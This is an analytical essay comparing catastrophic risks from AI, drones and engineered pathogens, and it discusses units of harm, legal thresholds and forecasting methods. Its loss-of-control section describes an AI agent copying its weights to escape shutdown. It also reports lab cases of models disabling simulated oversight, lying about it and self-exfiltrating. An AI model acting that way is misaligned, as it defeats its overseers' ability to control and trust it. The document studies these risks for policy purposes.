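# Comparing catastrophic risks from AI, robotics and genetic engineering, and responding when no method is agreed

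## Why these three technologies are compared, and what a common scale would be

Researchers have described possible accidents and attacks involving artificial intelligence (AI), robotics and genetic engineering that would harm people all over the world. None of the three has caused such a catastrophe so far, so there are no records of how often one happens or how many people it tends to kill. Governments and research funders still have to decide how much to spend on preventing each kind of catastrophe, and whether some work in these fields should stop. A common scale, meaning a single measure for ranking all three dangers or adding them up, would make those decisions easier. People disagree about whether such a scale can exist.

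The best-known grouping comes from Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, grouped genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics for two reasons. First, engineered organisms, molecular machines and robots might all copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Second, nuclear weapons had required rare materials and guarded information, but he thought the newer technologies would need no large facilities, so a small group could do enormous damage with knowledge alone.

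Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies and even stop seeking certain kinds of knowledge. He first considered defensive shields and rejected them. Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology theorist, had proposed a sort of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy answered that it might attack the biosphere itself. He cited biological weapons as a precedent for relinquishment, since the United States gave them up unilaterally because others could easily copy what had taken great effort to create. He conceded that checking compliance would be harder this time because the same research serves medicine and commerce.

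John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied to Joy within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) and at greater length in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They argued that Joy had extrapolated from the technology and left out society. As late as 1974, nuclear experts expected some 4,000 American power plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100 after protests, regulation and neighbors' objections. Genetically modified crops had just run into boycotts too. They also doubted that anything replicates without help from its surroundings. A virus that kills too efficiently destroys its own hosts, and human hosts can organize against it. They warned that overestimating a threat also does damage, as when Malthus's arithmetic of population became a rationale for the repressive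 Poor Laws.

The examples of nuclear power and crops are good evidence that a society can slow an industry, but weaker evidence about Joy's small group, because a boycott does not affect people who have nothing to sell. The passages on robots have aged badly. Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old. They also cited a conference in 2000 where robotics experts settled on zero when asked to rate, from zero to five, the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings.

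Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits, attacked relinquishment itself in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The author is almost certainly the institute's president, Max More, because its press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), attributes a nearly identical sentence to him. More thought relinquishment unworkable, because six billion people would never agree to it and a partial ban would disarm only the responsible. He also thought it unethical, because it would leave billions to die of diseases that the technologies might cure. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, in which a possible infinite loss settles the matter whatever its probability, and said Joy had biased the argument by assuming that relinquishment would work and sacrifice little. He accepted narrower precautions, such as molecular machines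 that stop working without some rare ingredient. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, quoted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, wrote that people cannot say even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society, so they can hardly judge in advance which technologies to forgo.

More also dismissed genetic engineering as an insignificant danger next to nanotechnology and runaway AI, so the order of the three was already in dispute in 2000. The list of dangers has changed since then. When Joy wrote, the Doomsday Clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* stood at nine minutes to midnight and reflected only nuclear danger. In January 2026 the Bulletin moved it to 85 seconds, and UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists AI and disinformation among the reasons, alongside nuclear treaties and climate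 change. The Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026) opens with AI and does not mention nanotechnology. The Bulletin's *The biosecurity outlook* (2026) also discusses AI, as a tool for designing pathogens. AI therefore enters the comparison both as a danger of its own and as something that can make another danger worse.

### Three scenarios

Loss of control is the AI scenario that differs most from older technological accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. For this to happen, a system must have the necessary abilities, such as evading monitoring and copying itself. It must also tend to use them, either because someone instructed it to or because training produced goals its developers did not intend. And people must have deployed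 it with enough access and permissions. For example, a company might give an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) full access to its cloud computing accounts. The agent could then copy its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to outside servers and keep running there after the company switches off the original. The harm spreads through networks and rented machines, as software does.

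Researchers have seen parts of this in laboratories. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, and one model copied to new servers what the experimenters had presented as its own weights. The February 2026 report judged that systems could not yet operate autonomously for long enough to bring about the whole scenario. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) noted research on agents with high levels of cyber autonomy, though it still classed the evidence as relevant to component capabilities, not full loss of control. Its definition of loss of control also covers people who passively cede control. Joy had quoted a passage describing this, in which people come to depend on machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide.

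*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts incidents by whether people could regain control of such a system. Where regaining control is possible but extremely damaging, responders would cut off what the system needs to run. They would begin with targeted isolation and, in the gravest class, go as far as shutting down power and accepting catastrophic collateral damage. Even then, dormant copies on scattered devices might start up again when the power came back. Where regaining control is impossible, only preparation beforehand helps. This is a planning framework, and no incident of that size has happened. Experts still disagree about whether one could. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them.

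An AI system can also contribute to harm by giving an attacker knowledge they lack. The damage then spreads in whatever way the weapon does. The company that runs the system can refuse requests and close accounts, but it cannot take back what the attacker has already learned. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the report found substantial uncertainty about how much difference this help makes, given the practical barriers to making biological weapons.

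For robotics, Joy had in mind a robot species that builds improved copies of itself. In a nearer scenario, which needs no replication, a state or an armed group launches tens of thousands of cheap drones that select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The harm is caused by whoever gives the order or, if the targeting software fails, by whoever deployed it. The swarm grows only as fast as its owner can build or buy drones, but a handful of people could now command a force that once took an army. Defenders can jam the drones, shoot them down, wait for the batteries to run out or strike the factory. Stopping is harder when two sides' systems react to each other faster than commanders can follow. Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers for this kind of runaway interaction. It is difficult to see drones alone ending humanity. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists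 mentions autonomous systems only in a list of military uses of AI and says more about nuclear command, where people might rely too heavily on decision aids they cannot inspect.

The genetic scenario is an engineered pathogen. Joy called it a "White Plague", after a novel in which a molecular biologist releases a contagious disease in revenge. An army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory could release the pathogen, and infected people would then spread it without further action by its maker. Quarantine, treatment and vaccines can stop an outbreak if health services notice it early, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that the United States cut back disease surveillance and public health staff in 2025.

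Mirror bacteria are a more extreme case. Nearly all of life's large molecules exist in only one of two possible mirror-image forms, and some scientists have proposed building cells from the opposite form. In late 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries concluded that such a cell could find enough nutrients to grow in people, animals, plants and the open environment, and that it could plausibly escape predators and immune systems. Unchecked growth might kill people, animals and plants on a vast scale. The scientists urged colleagues not to make a mirror cell without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Brown and Duguid relied on the environment to keep replication in check, which it would fail to do for mirror bacteria if the scientists are right.

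Joy grouped his technologies together because of self-replication. The pathogen has this property fully, AI software has it as long as there are computers to copy it to, and the drones hardly have it at all. All three could still cause harm with no precedent.

### Risk, uncertainty and catastrophe

Risk, in the usual technical sense, combines the likelihood of a harm with its size. A tail risk is an unlikely but very harmful outcome. A global catastrophe seriously damages human well-being or civilization worldwide, and an existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The number of deaths alone does not determine whether a catastrophe is existential. Humanity might eventually recover from a plague that killed a tenth of the population. An irreversible loss of control to AI systems need not end in extinction, as Gruetzemacher notes, but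 it could permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects even if it killed fewer people than the plague.

The term "tail risk" implies that an event is unlikely. Joy would not have accepted the term for human extinction, because the estimates he cited were too high. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk at 30 percent or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

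In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases in which people can measure the probability. In one of his examples, a champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can enter the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so singular that there are no similar cases to count. A good theory can sometimes replace the count. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and Joy reports that a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. No comparable theory gives the chance that an AI system will escape control, or that somebody will build a mirror cell.

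Many statisticians reject Knight's division because anyone can attach a number to a belief by asking which bets they would take on it. That works well enough for one person, but it does not tell a government whose number to use when informed people differ. Decision analysts speak of deep uncertainty when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Loss of control seems to meet all three conditions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about which combination of abilities would cause it and how likely it is. On the value of the outcomes, More wrote in the Extropy Institute essay that he found mere survival ethically inadequate and would not necessarily choose relinquishment even if it improved the odds, so better data would not settle his disagreement with Joy.

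### Four meanings of a common scale

The most demanding common scale is a single numerical measure, such as expected deaths per year. A unit of AI risk would then equal a unit of pandemic risk, and an official could add the two or divide either by the cost of preventing it. Such a measure requires an agreed unit of harm, a probability for every case and a rule for combining them. The Doomsday Clock is similar in that it combines different dangers into one reading, but its seconds do not correspond to any amount of harm.

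A ranking requires less than a common scale because it puts the dangers in order without measuring how far apart they are, as More did when he placed genetic engineering below AI. Some AI developers use risk matrices, which are grids that sort dangers by likelihood and impact. A funder can use a ranking to decide where to look first, but not to work out whether the top danger deserves twice as much money as the next one or fifty times as much.

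A common scale can also be a legal threshold, a level of risk above which the law forbids an activity or requires safeguards, whatever the technology. The authorities then only have to decide whether an activity exceeds the threshold. They still have to set it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as difficult for loss of control with present evidence.

Finally, by a common scale people may mean a single procedure, with the same rules in every field about who must produce evidence, who checks it and when to review it again. An AI model, a drone fleet and a virus experiment could each have a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Reviewers could then compare the three side by side (comparative risk analysis) without merging them into one metric (integrated risk analysis).

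A numerical measure ranks the dangers and makes it easy to set a common threshold, but a common review procedure doesn't require such a measure. A person can therefore demand equally strict review of AI laboratories and virus laboratories and still deny that any number expresses both dangers. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "acceptably safe". Each field may set its own standard, but if virus reviewers stop work that seems less dangerous than work AI reviewers allow, somebody will ask why, and the answer has to compare the two dangers in some way.

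Should societies weigh the catastrophic risks of AI, robotics and genetic engineering on one scale, and if so, in which of these senses? And when they have no agreed method for doing so, how should they choose a proportionate response? A precaution is proportionate if its cost and severity fit the size, likelihood and reversibility of the harm, as far as anyone knows them.

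## What counts as harm: deaths, money and permanent loss

People need a way to measure a harm before they can judge whether a precaution is proportionate to it. The main candidates are deaths, lost consumption, loss of the ability to recover, and loss of human control over institutions.

### Deaths

Deaths are the obvious unit for measuring harm from a pandemic or a war, because nobody has to put a price on a life and a poor person counts as much as a rich one. But counting deaths is harder than it seems. The World Health Organization estimated that about 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without COVID-19, while governments had reported only 5.4 million deaths from the disease.

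A death toll leaves out the injured and the ages of the dead. If a disease kills a million people aged eighty and a war kills a million people aged twenty, the tolls are equal, but the war destroys perhaps six times as many years of life. Health economists therefore often use disability-adjusted life years, which add the years lost to early death to the years people live in poor health. The years in poor health are weighted by how bad the condition is, and somebody has to choose those weights. Neither measure shows whether the survivors still have a working society.

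### Money

Consumption is what people use up, such as food, housing and medical care. Measuring harm as lost consumption includes damage that kills nobody. It also uses the same unit as the cost of prevention, so an official can compare the two directly. But simply adding up losses gives every lost dollar the same weight, whoever loses it. Economists often correct for this by assuming that welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption. On that assumption, losing $1,000 a year is about 69 times as bad for someone living on $2,000 as for someone living on $100,000.

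Averages can also mislead when many people die. The Black Death killed at least a third of England's population, and surviving laborers' wages later rose. Someone who looked only at consumption per head might conclude that the plague had done some good.

Economists usually convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a person would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, divided by the size of that reduction. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists estimate this value from surveys and from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation has recently used a little over $13 million. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck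 similarly convert deaths into lost consumption to budget for several catastrophes together.

The method is hard to apply to catastrophes because its estimates come from small risks. At $10 million each, the lives of eight billion people come to $80 quadrillion, roughly 700 times what the world economy produces in a year. Nobody could pay that, so the figure can't represent willingness to pay. People also pay less for safety when they have less money. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2017), by Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman, puts the average value per life in low-income countries at about $100,000. An analyst who used national values would count a pandemic in Malawi as a far smaller disaster than one with the same death toll in Switzerland. Using one value everywhere would avoid this, but that value would no longer reflect what people in either country would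 pay.

There is also a moral objection. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that wages in dangerous jobs do not reveal how much people value their lives, since many workers have few alternatives. And a miner who accepts a risk for extra pay has not agreed to let a virus laboratory impose the same risk on his children. Defenders of putting a monetary value on life answer that governments with limited budgets trade lives against money anyway. If a government spends $50 million per life saved on one program and refuses to spend $1 million per life on another, more people die than necessary. This is a good argument for using a monetary value to choose between road barriers and smoke alarms, but it is less persuasive for a danger that could kill a large share of the people whose payments that value is based on.

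### The last one percent

Two catastrophes with the same death toll can lead to very different futures if the survivors of only one can rebuild. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the 99 percent war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Measured by deaths alone, they would be right, because the first difference is 99 percent of the population and the second is 1 percent.

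Parfit thought the difference between killing 99 percent of people and killing everyone was very much larger than the difference between peace and killing 99 percent. Civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for at least another billion, so nearly all of human history could still lie ahead. If about 80 million people, 1 percent of today's population, survived, their descendants could eventually have that history, but extinction would rule it out. Parfit expected agreement both from people who want as much happiness as possible and from people who care more about science, art and progress toward a just world.

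Some philosophers reply that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Jan Narveson held that we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create more happy people. On this view, people who never exist lose nothing, so extinction is worse than the 99 percent war mainly because another 80 million people die. Parfit pointed out an awkward consequence of this view. Large policies change who meets whom and therefore which children people have. If a government poisons the soil for centuries, the people who later live on it would not have existed under a cleaner policy, so a strict follower of the view has to say that the government harmed none of them.

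Other critics accept that future people count but doubt there will be so many. David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that people who think extinction is likely this century should expect a short future unless the danger later falls sharply. If the risk stayed at 20 percent per century, humanity would last only about four more centuries on average, and preventing extinction now would be worth far less than Parfit's billion years suggest. The future might also contain more misery than happiness, though this objection, like Thorstad's, depends on forecasts that nobody can check.

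Samuel Scheffler reaches part of Parfit's conclusion without counting unborn people. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he argues that much of what people do now, such as cancer research, would lose its point if they knew that no one would come after them. That makes extinction especially bad for the living, though hardly millions of times worse than the 99 percent war. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber found that most respondents did not consider extinction uniquely bad, as Parfit expected. More of them did when asked to think about long-term consequences, though the survey can't show which reaction is correct.

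This argument matters a great deal when comparing the three technologies, because extinction seems more plausible from AI or mirror bacteria than from drones. Someone who fully accepts Parfit's comparison will probably consider even a small chance of extinction more serious than a much larger chance of a terrible war, while someone who counts only deaths among the living may well consider the war risk more serious.

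### Control, and why the units may not combine

People could also stay alive and prosperous but permanently lose their say over how society runs. Counting deaths or lost consumption would not measure this loss. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) therefore separate three endpoints in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*: the death of every human being, the permanent loss of the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilization, and the permanent loss of meaningful human influence over civilization's direction. They write the state of the world as a list of three entries (biological survival, civilizational capacity and human agency), which they say "need not share a scale".

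Sienicki and Sienicki use "agency" to mean people's ability, through their institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI systems operate. It does not require people to supervise every machine. A society might lose agency gradually, as officials hand over one decision after another for sensible reasons, until they keep formal authority but have no realistic way to take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki represent agency as a number from 0 to 1, but they offer no way to measure it and leave open how influence should be divided among people. If ten people controlled all of a country's AI systems, the systems would be under human control, but most of the population would have very little influence over them.

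They also require anyone who calls a loss permanent to explain why recovery would remain impossible. A long disruption does not prove that the loss is permanent, because a society that has not recovered after a hundred years may still recover later.

The probabilities of the three endpoints are also hard to combine, because the endpoints can overlap. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance, a number invented for illustration. The chance of avoiding all three would be 90 percent if they always happened together, and 70 percent if no two could happen together. Multiplying 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 gives about 73 percent, but that is correct only if the three are independent, which Sienicki and Sienicki do not assume. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't estimate the probability of extinction. They make a good case that a death count is incomplete, but they don't show that nobody could ever agree on how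 to trade one endpoint against another.

### The numbers in law

Legislators have mostly avoided these questions by drawing a line. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, gives the definition of catastrophic risk. It is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

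- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is already public in similar form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

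New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators originally passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages, according to Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its starting date as January 1, 2027. The amended bill from the New York State Senate now has California's definition, with "more than fifty people", "more than one billion dollars" and the same three kinds of conduct. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

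California also lowered its threshold for deaths and serious injuries. It was more than 100 people in an earlier draft of SB 53, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and more than 50 in the Assembly's analysis for a September 2025 hearing. The $1 billion threshold stayed the same. If the two thresholds are treated as equivalent, the implied value of each death or serious injury was about $10 million in the draft and about $20 million in the final law. Any law with one threshold in deaths and another in dollars implies some exchange rate, though the legislators probably did not intend to set a price.

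Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes a draft federal bill from the AI developer Anthropic that would use the same figures for a stronger power. A judge could suspend a model that posed an imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. In California, the definition mainly determines what developers must assess, publish and report. A threshold of 50 casualties may be sensible for requiring paperwork but wrong for stopping a model. Researchers often use "catastrophic" to mean something much larger. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives the examples of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order.

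The European Union's definition of systemic risk sets no threshold in deaths or money. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) repeats the definition in the EU's AI Act. A systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The code lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also treats difficulty of reversal as one sign of a systemic risk.

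The European list therefore includes loss of control even if nobody dies, while California's definition covers a model's escape only if it could contribute to enough casualties or damage. The European wording covers more kinds of harm but gives less guidance on how much is too much. Developers who sign the code write their own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as voluntary and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

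The main biosafety rules have no comparable casualty figure. The US National Institutes of Health sorts microbes into four risk groups by whether they make healthy adults ill, how serious the illness is and whether treatment exists. Its guidelines require special approval for cloning toxins with a median lethal dose below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, but that number measures the toxin's strength, not how many people might be exposed to it. A US policy of May 2024 described pathogens with pandemic potential in words, as likely to spread widely and uncontrollably and to cause moderate to severe disease or death.

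Weapons law also mostly defines unacceptable harm in words rather than numbers. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons regardless of how few people they might kill. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage, but provides no formula for comparing the two. The negotiators of the 1976 convention on environmental warfare were more specific, agreeing that "widespread" damage meant an area of several hundred square kilometers. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for strikes that they expected to kill more than 30 civilians, but this was an internal rule for one war. A common legal threshold for all three technologies would therefore need casualty figures that two of the fields have never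 adopted.

### Three invented catastrophes

The figures in this example are invented to show how the choice of unit changes the ranking of three catastrophes. In the first, an engineered virus spreads worldwide until a vaccine stops it, and economies recover within three years. In the second, AI systems that run power grids and payments in many countries fail at the same time. Relatively few people die, but rebuilding takes ten years. In the third, two states fight a war with autonomous weapons, and the winning side's leaders keep a drone force so strong that their people have no realistic way to remove them from power.

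| Invented case | Deaths | Lost consumption | Time until recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 20 million (worst) | $8 trillion (second) | 3 years (third) |
| Failure of AI-run infrastructure | 200,000 (third) | $15 trillion (worst) | 10 years (second) |
| War with autonomous weapons | 2 million (second) | $3 trillion (third) | Never, as far as anyone can tell (worst) |

Each case is the worst on one measure. An official could rank them on a single scale by putting a dollar value on each death and adding the financial losses. At $10 million per life, the pandemic costs $208 trillion, the war $23 trillion and the infrastructure failure $17 trillion, the same ranking as by deaths. But if a life is valued below about $6.7 million, the infrastructure failure costs more than the war, and below about $350,000 it also costs more than the pandemic. The average value that Viscusi and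 Masterman found for low-income countries is below both thresholds, so using it would rank the infrastructure failure worst.

The pandemic ranks above the war at any positive value of a life, because it causes both more deaths and more lost consumption. To rank the war first, the official must put a price on lasting political control or decide that irreversible harms always come before reversible ones. Applied strictly, that rule would put one village's permanent loss of self-government above 20 million deaths, so the official would still have to say how large an irreversible loss must be to come first. The "never" in the table is also a forecast, and people have wrongly expected many dictatorships to last.

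California's thresholds would not help rank the three cases, since all of them exceed the thresholds thousands of times over. The statutory definition also might not cover all three. The pandemic would qualify only if a frontier model had given expert-level help or if the case met the definition in some other way. The infrastructure failure might not qualify if it were an ordinary malfunction with no cyberattack, crime or escape from control.

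## Where the probabilities come from

An official who has chosen a unit of harm still needs to know how likely each catastrophe is. People estimate such probabilities by counting past cases, modeling the chain of causes, asking experts, or arguing from general principles. All four methods are hard to apply to an event that has never happened, though for different reasons.

### Counting past cases

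Estimating a frequency requires a list of past events, a period of time and a rule for which events count. Natural plagues come closest to having all three. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). One question was how likely a natural pathogen was to kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that teams most often put the historical rate at 0.3 to 0.35 percent a year, which implies a chance of roughly 20 to 24 percent by 2100. They disagreed about how far back to look and how much to trust old death tolls.

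Most participants then gave lower figures, mainly because of vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance. The final medians were 8.14 percent among biorisk experts and 3.63 percent among superforecasters, who are generalists who did well in earlier forecasting contests. So even for the danger with the best records, participants used their judgment to reduce the historical figure by a factor of about three to six.

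Attacks and laboratory accidents were harder to count. Some forecasters wanted to include only confirmed bioweapon attacks. Others wanted to add failed attempts, or cases in which a group would have used a bioweapon if it had obtained one. Most counted only events that fully met the question's terms, which gave a count of zero for most of the bioweapon questions.

Even when an event has never happened, the record gives some information about how likely it is. By a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* years without an event, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n* a year. Scientists first spliced genes into a living organism in 1973, so after 53 years without an engineered pandemic, the upper limit is about 5.7 percent a year, or one every 18 years. That limit is very high, and the record is equally consistent with a rate of zero. The rule also assumes that the danger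 has stayed constant, but making DNA has become far cheaper since 1973. AI agents have existed for only a few years, so their record is consistent with almost any rate. Human extinction could never appear in the record, because nobody would survive to record it.

### Modelling the causes

Engineers who lack a record of disasters often have records of smaller failures, and they can combine these in a fault tree. They start from the disaster and ask what would have to go wrong to produce it. Suppose a virus escapes from a laboratory if a worker becomes infected, which happens in one year out of 500, and quarantine then fails, which happens one time in ten. Multiplying gives 1 in 5,000 a year. If a broken air filter could also release the virus, at 1 in 10,000 a year, adding the two routes gives about 3 in 10,000. (These figures are invented.)

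The multiplication is correct only if 1 in 10 is the chance that quarantine fails once a worker has caught the virus. If the same rushed training causes both failures, the true risk might be close to 1 in 500. The tree also omits any route that nobody thought of. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and at least five cores had melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is a rate of about 1 in 3,000 per reactor per year. The comparison is rough because the study covered American designs. Even so, the nuclear industry had far better failure data than anyone has for AI.

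Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why the method transfers badly to AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, each with a known failure rate, but nobody can divide a neural network that way. An AI system might also itself discover ways to fail that its designers never listed. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

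Their own version therefore requires less precision. Assessors list what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and trace paths from these to harm in society. They place the likelihood and severity of each path in a coarse band, such as a factor of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. Outsiders can find weak assumptions much more easily this way. But where no data exist, the assessor still picks the band by judgment, so any errors in that judgment carry over into the report card. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, also doubt that fault trees alone can reveal much about catastrophic AI risk, because the risk depends on economic and political events as well as broken components.

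### One link in the chain

In a causal model of an AI-assisted pandemic, somebody has to want a pandemic, obtain materials, make the virus and release it, and then the virus has to spread. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of one step: whether large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) help beginners with the laboratory work. Leading models were already outperforming experts on written biology tests, but those tests don't cover the skills needed to handle cells and liquids.

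From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without LLMs and 77 to use the internet and leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to make people ill.

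The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no LLMs (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the LLM group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterward, they estimated that LLMs raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, though the data were also consistent with no benefit. People with LLMs got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They also received many wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

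The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, and it probably rules out a fivefold improvement. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of a catastrophe, because an attacker might be a trained biologist, work for a year or have partners. That risk depends mainly on the few most capable people who would ever try, and a trial of 153 volunteers is too small to measure how an LLM changes the odds for one person in 10,000. Newer models could also do better, and the trial does not show how much better.

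### Asking experts

When researchers have no counts or models to rely on, they ask people who know the field. The XPT was the most elaborate attempt to do this for global catastrophes. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts first forecast alone, then exchanged written arguments in teams and revised their numbers. The organizers paid for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. For the long-range forecasts, which can't be scored until 2100, they rewarded participants for correctly predicting the other participants' forecasts.

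In the XPT, a catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of humanity died within five years, and extinction included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar reports the medians for AI, and Williams reports the medians for engineered pathogens.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts in that field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
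| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |

The organizers feared that debating engineered pathogens would spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about these pathogens only in separate surveys, without written arguments. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, while about 30 AI experts answered the questions on AI.

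Both the experts and the superforecasters consider extinction from AI more likely than extinction from an engineered pathogen. The experts put it at three times as likely, and the superforecasters at 38 times. However, the biorisk experts' estimate for pathogens, 1 percent, is higher than the superforecasters' estimate for AI, 0.38 percent, so a funder who compared those two figures would rank pathogens as the greater danger.

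The biorisk forecasts are also hard to reconcile. The experts gave a higher chance of catastrophe from an engineered pathogen than the superforecasters did, yet they expected fewer biological attacks killing 100,000 people by 2050 and slightly fewer deadly laboratory escapes. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or that the experts may have had another route in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

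*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. The paper suggests that people may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, since no result would embarrass them for decades. Participants gave more ordinary explanations in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the question. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a smaller follow-up in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together. The concerned participants put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical ones put it at 0.12 percent.

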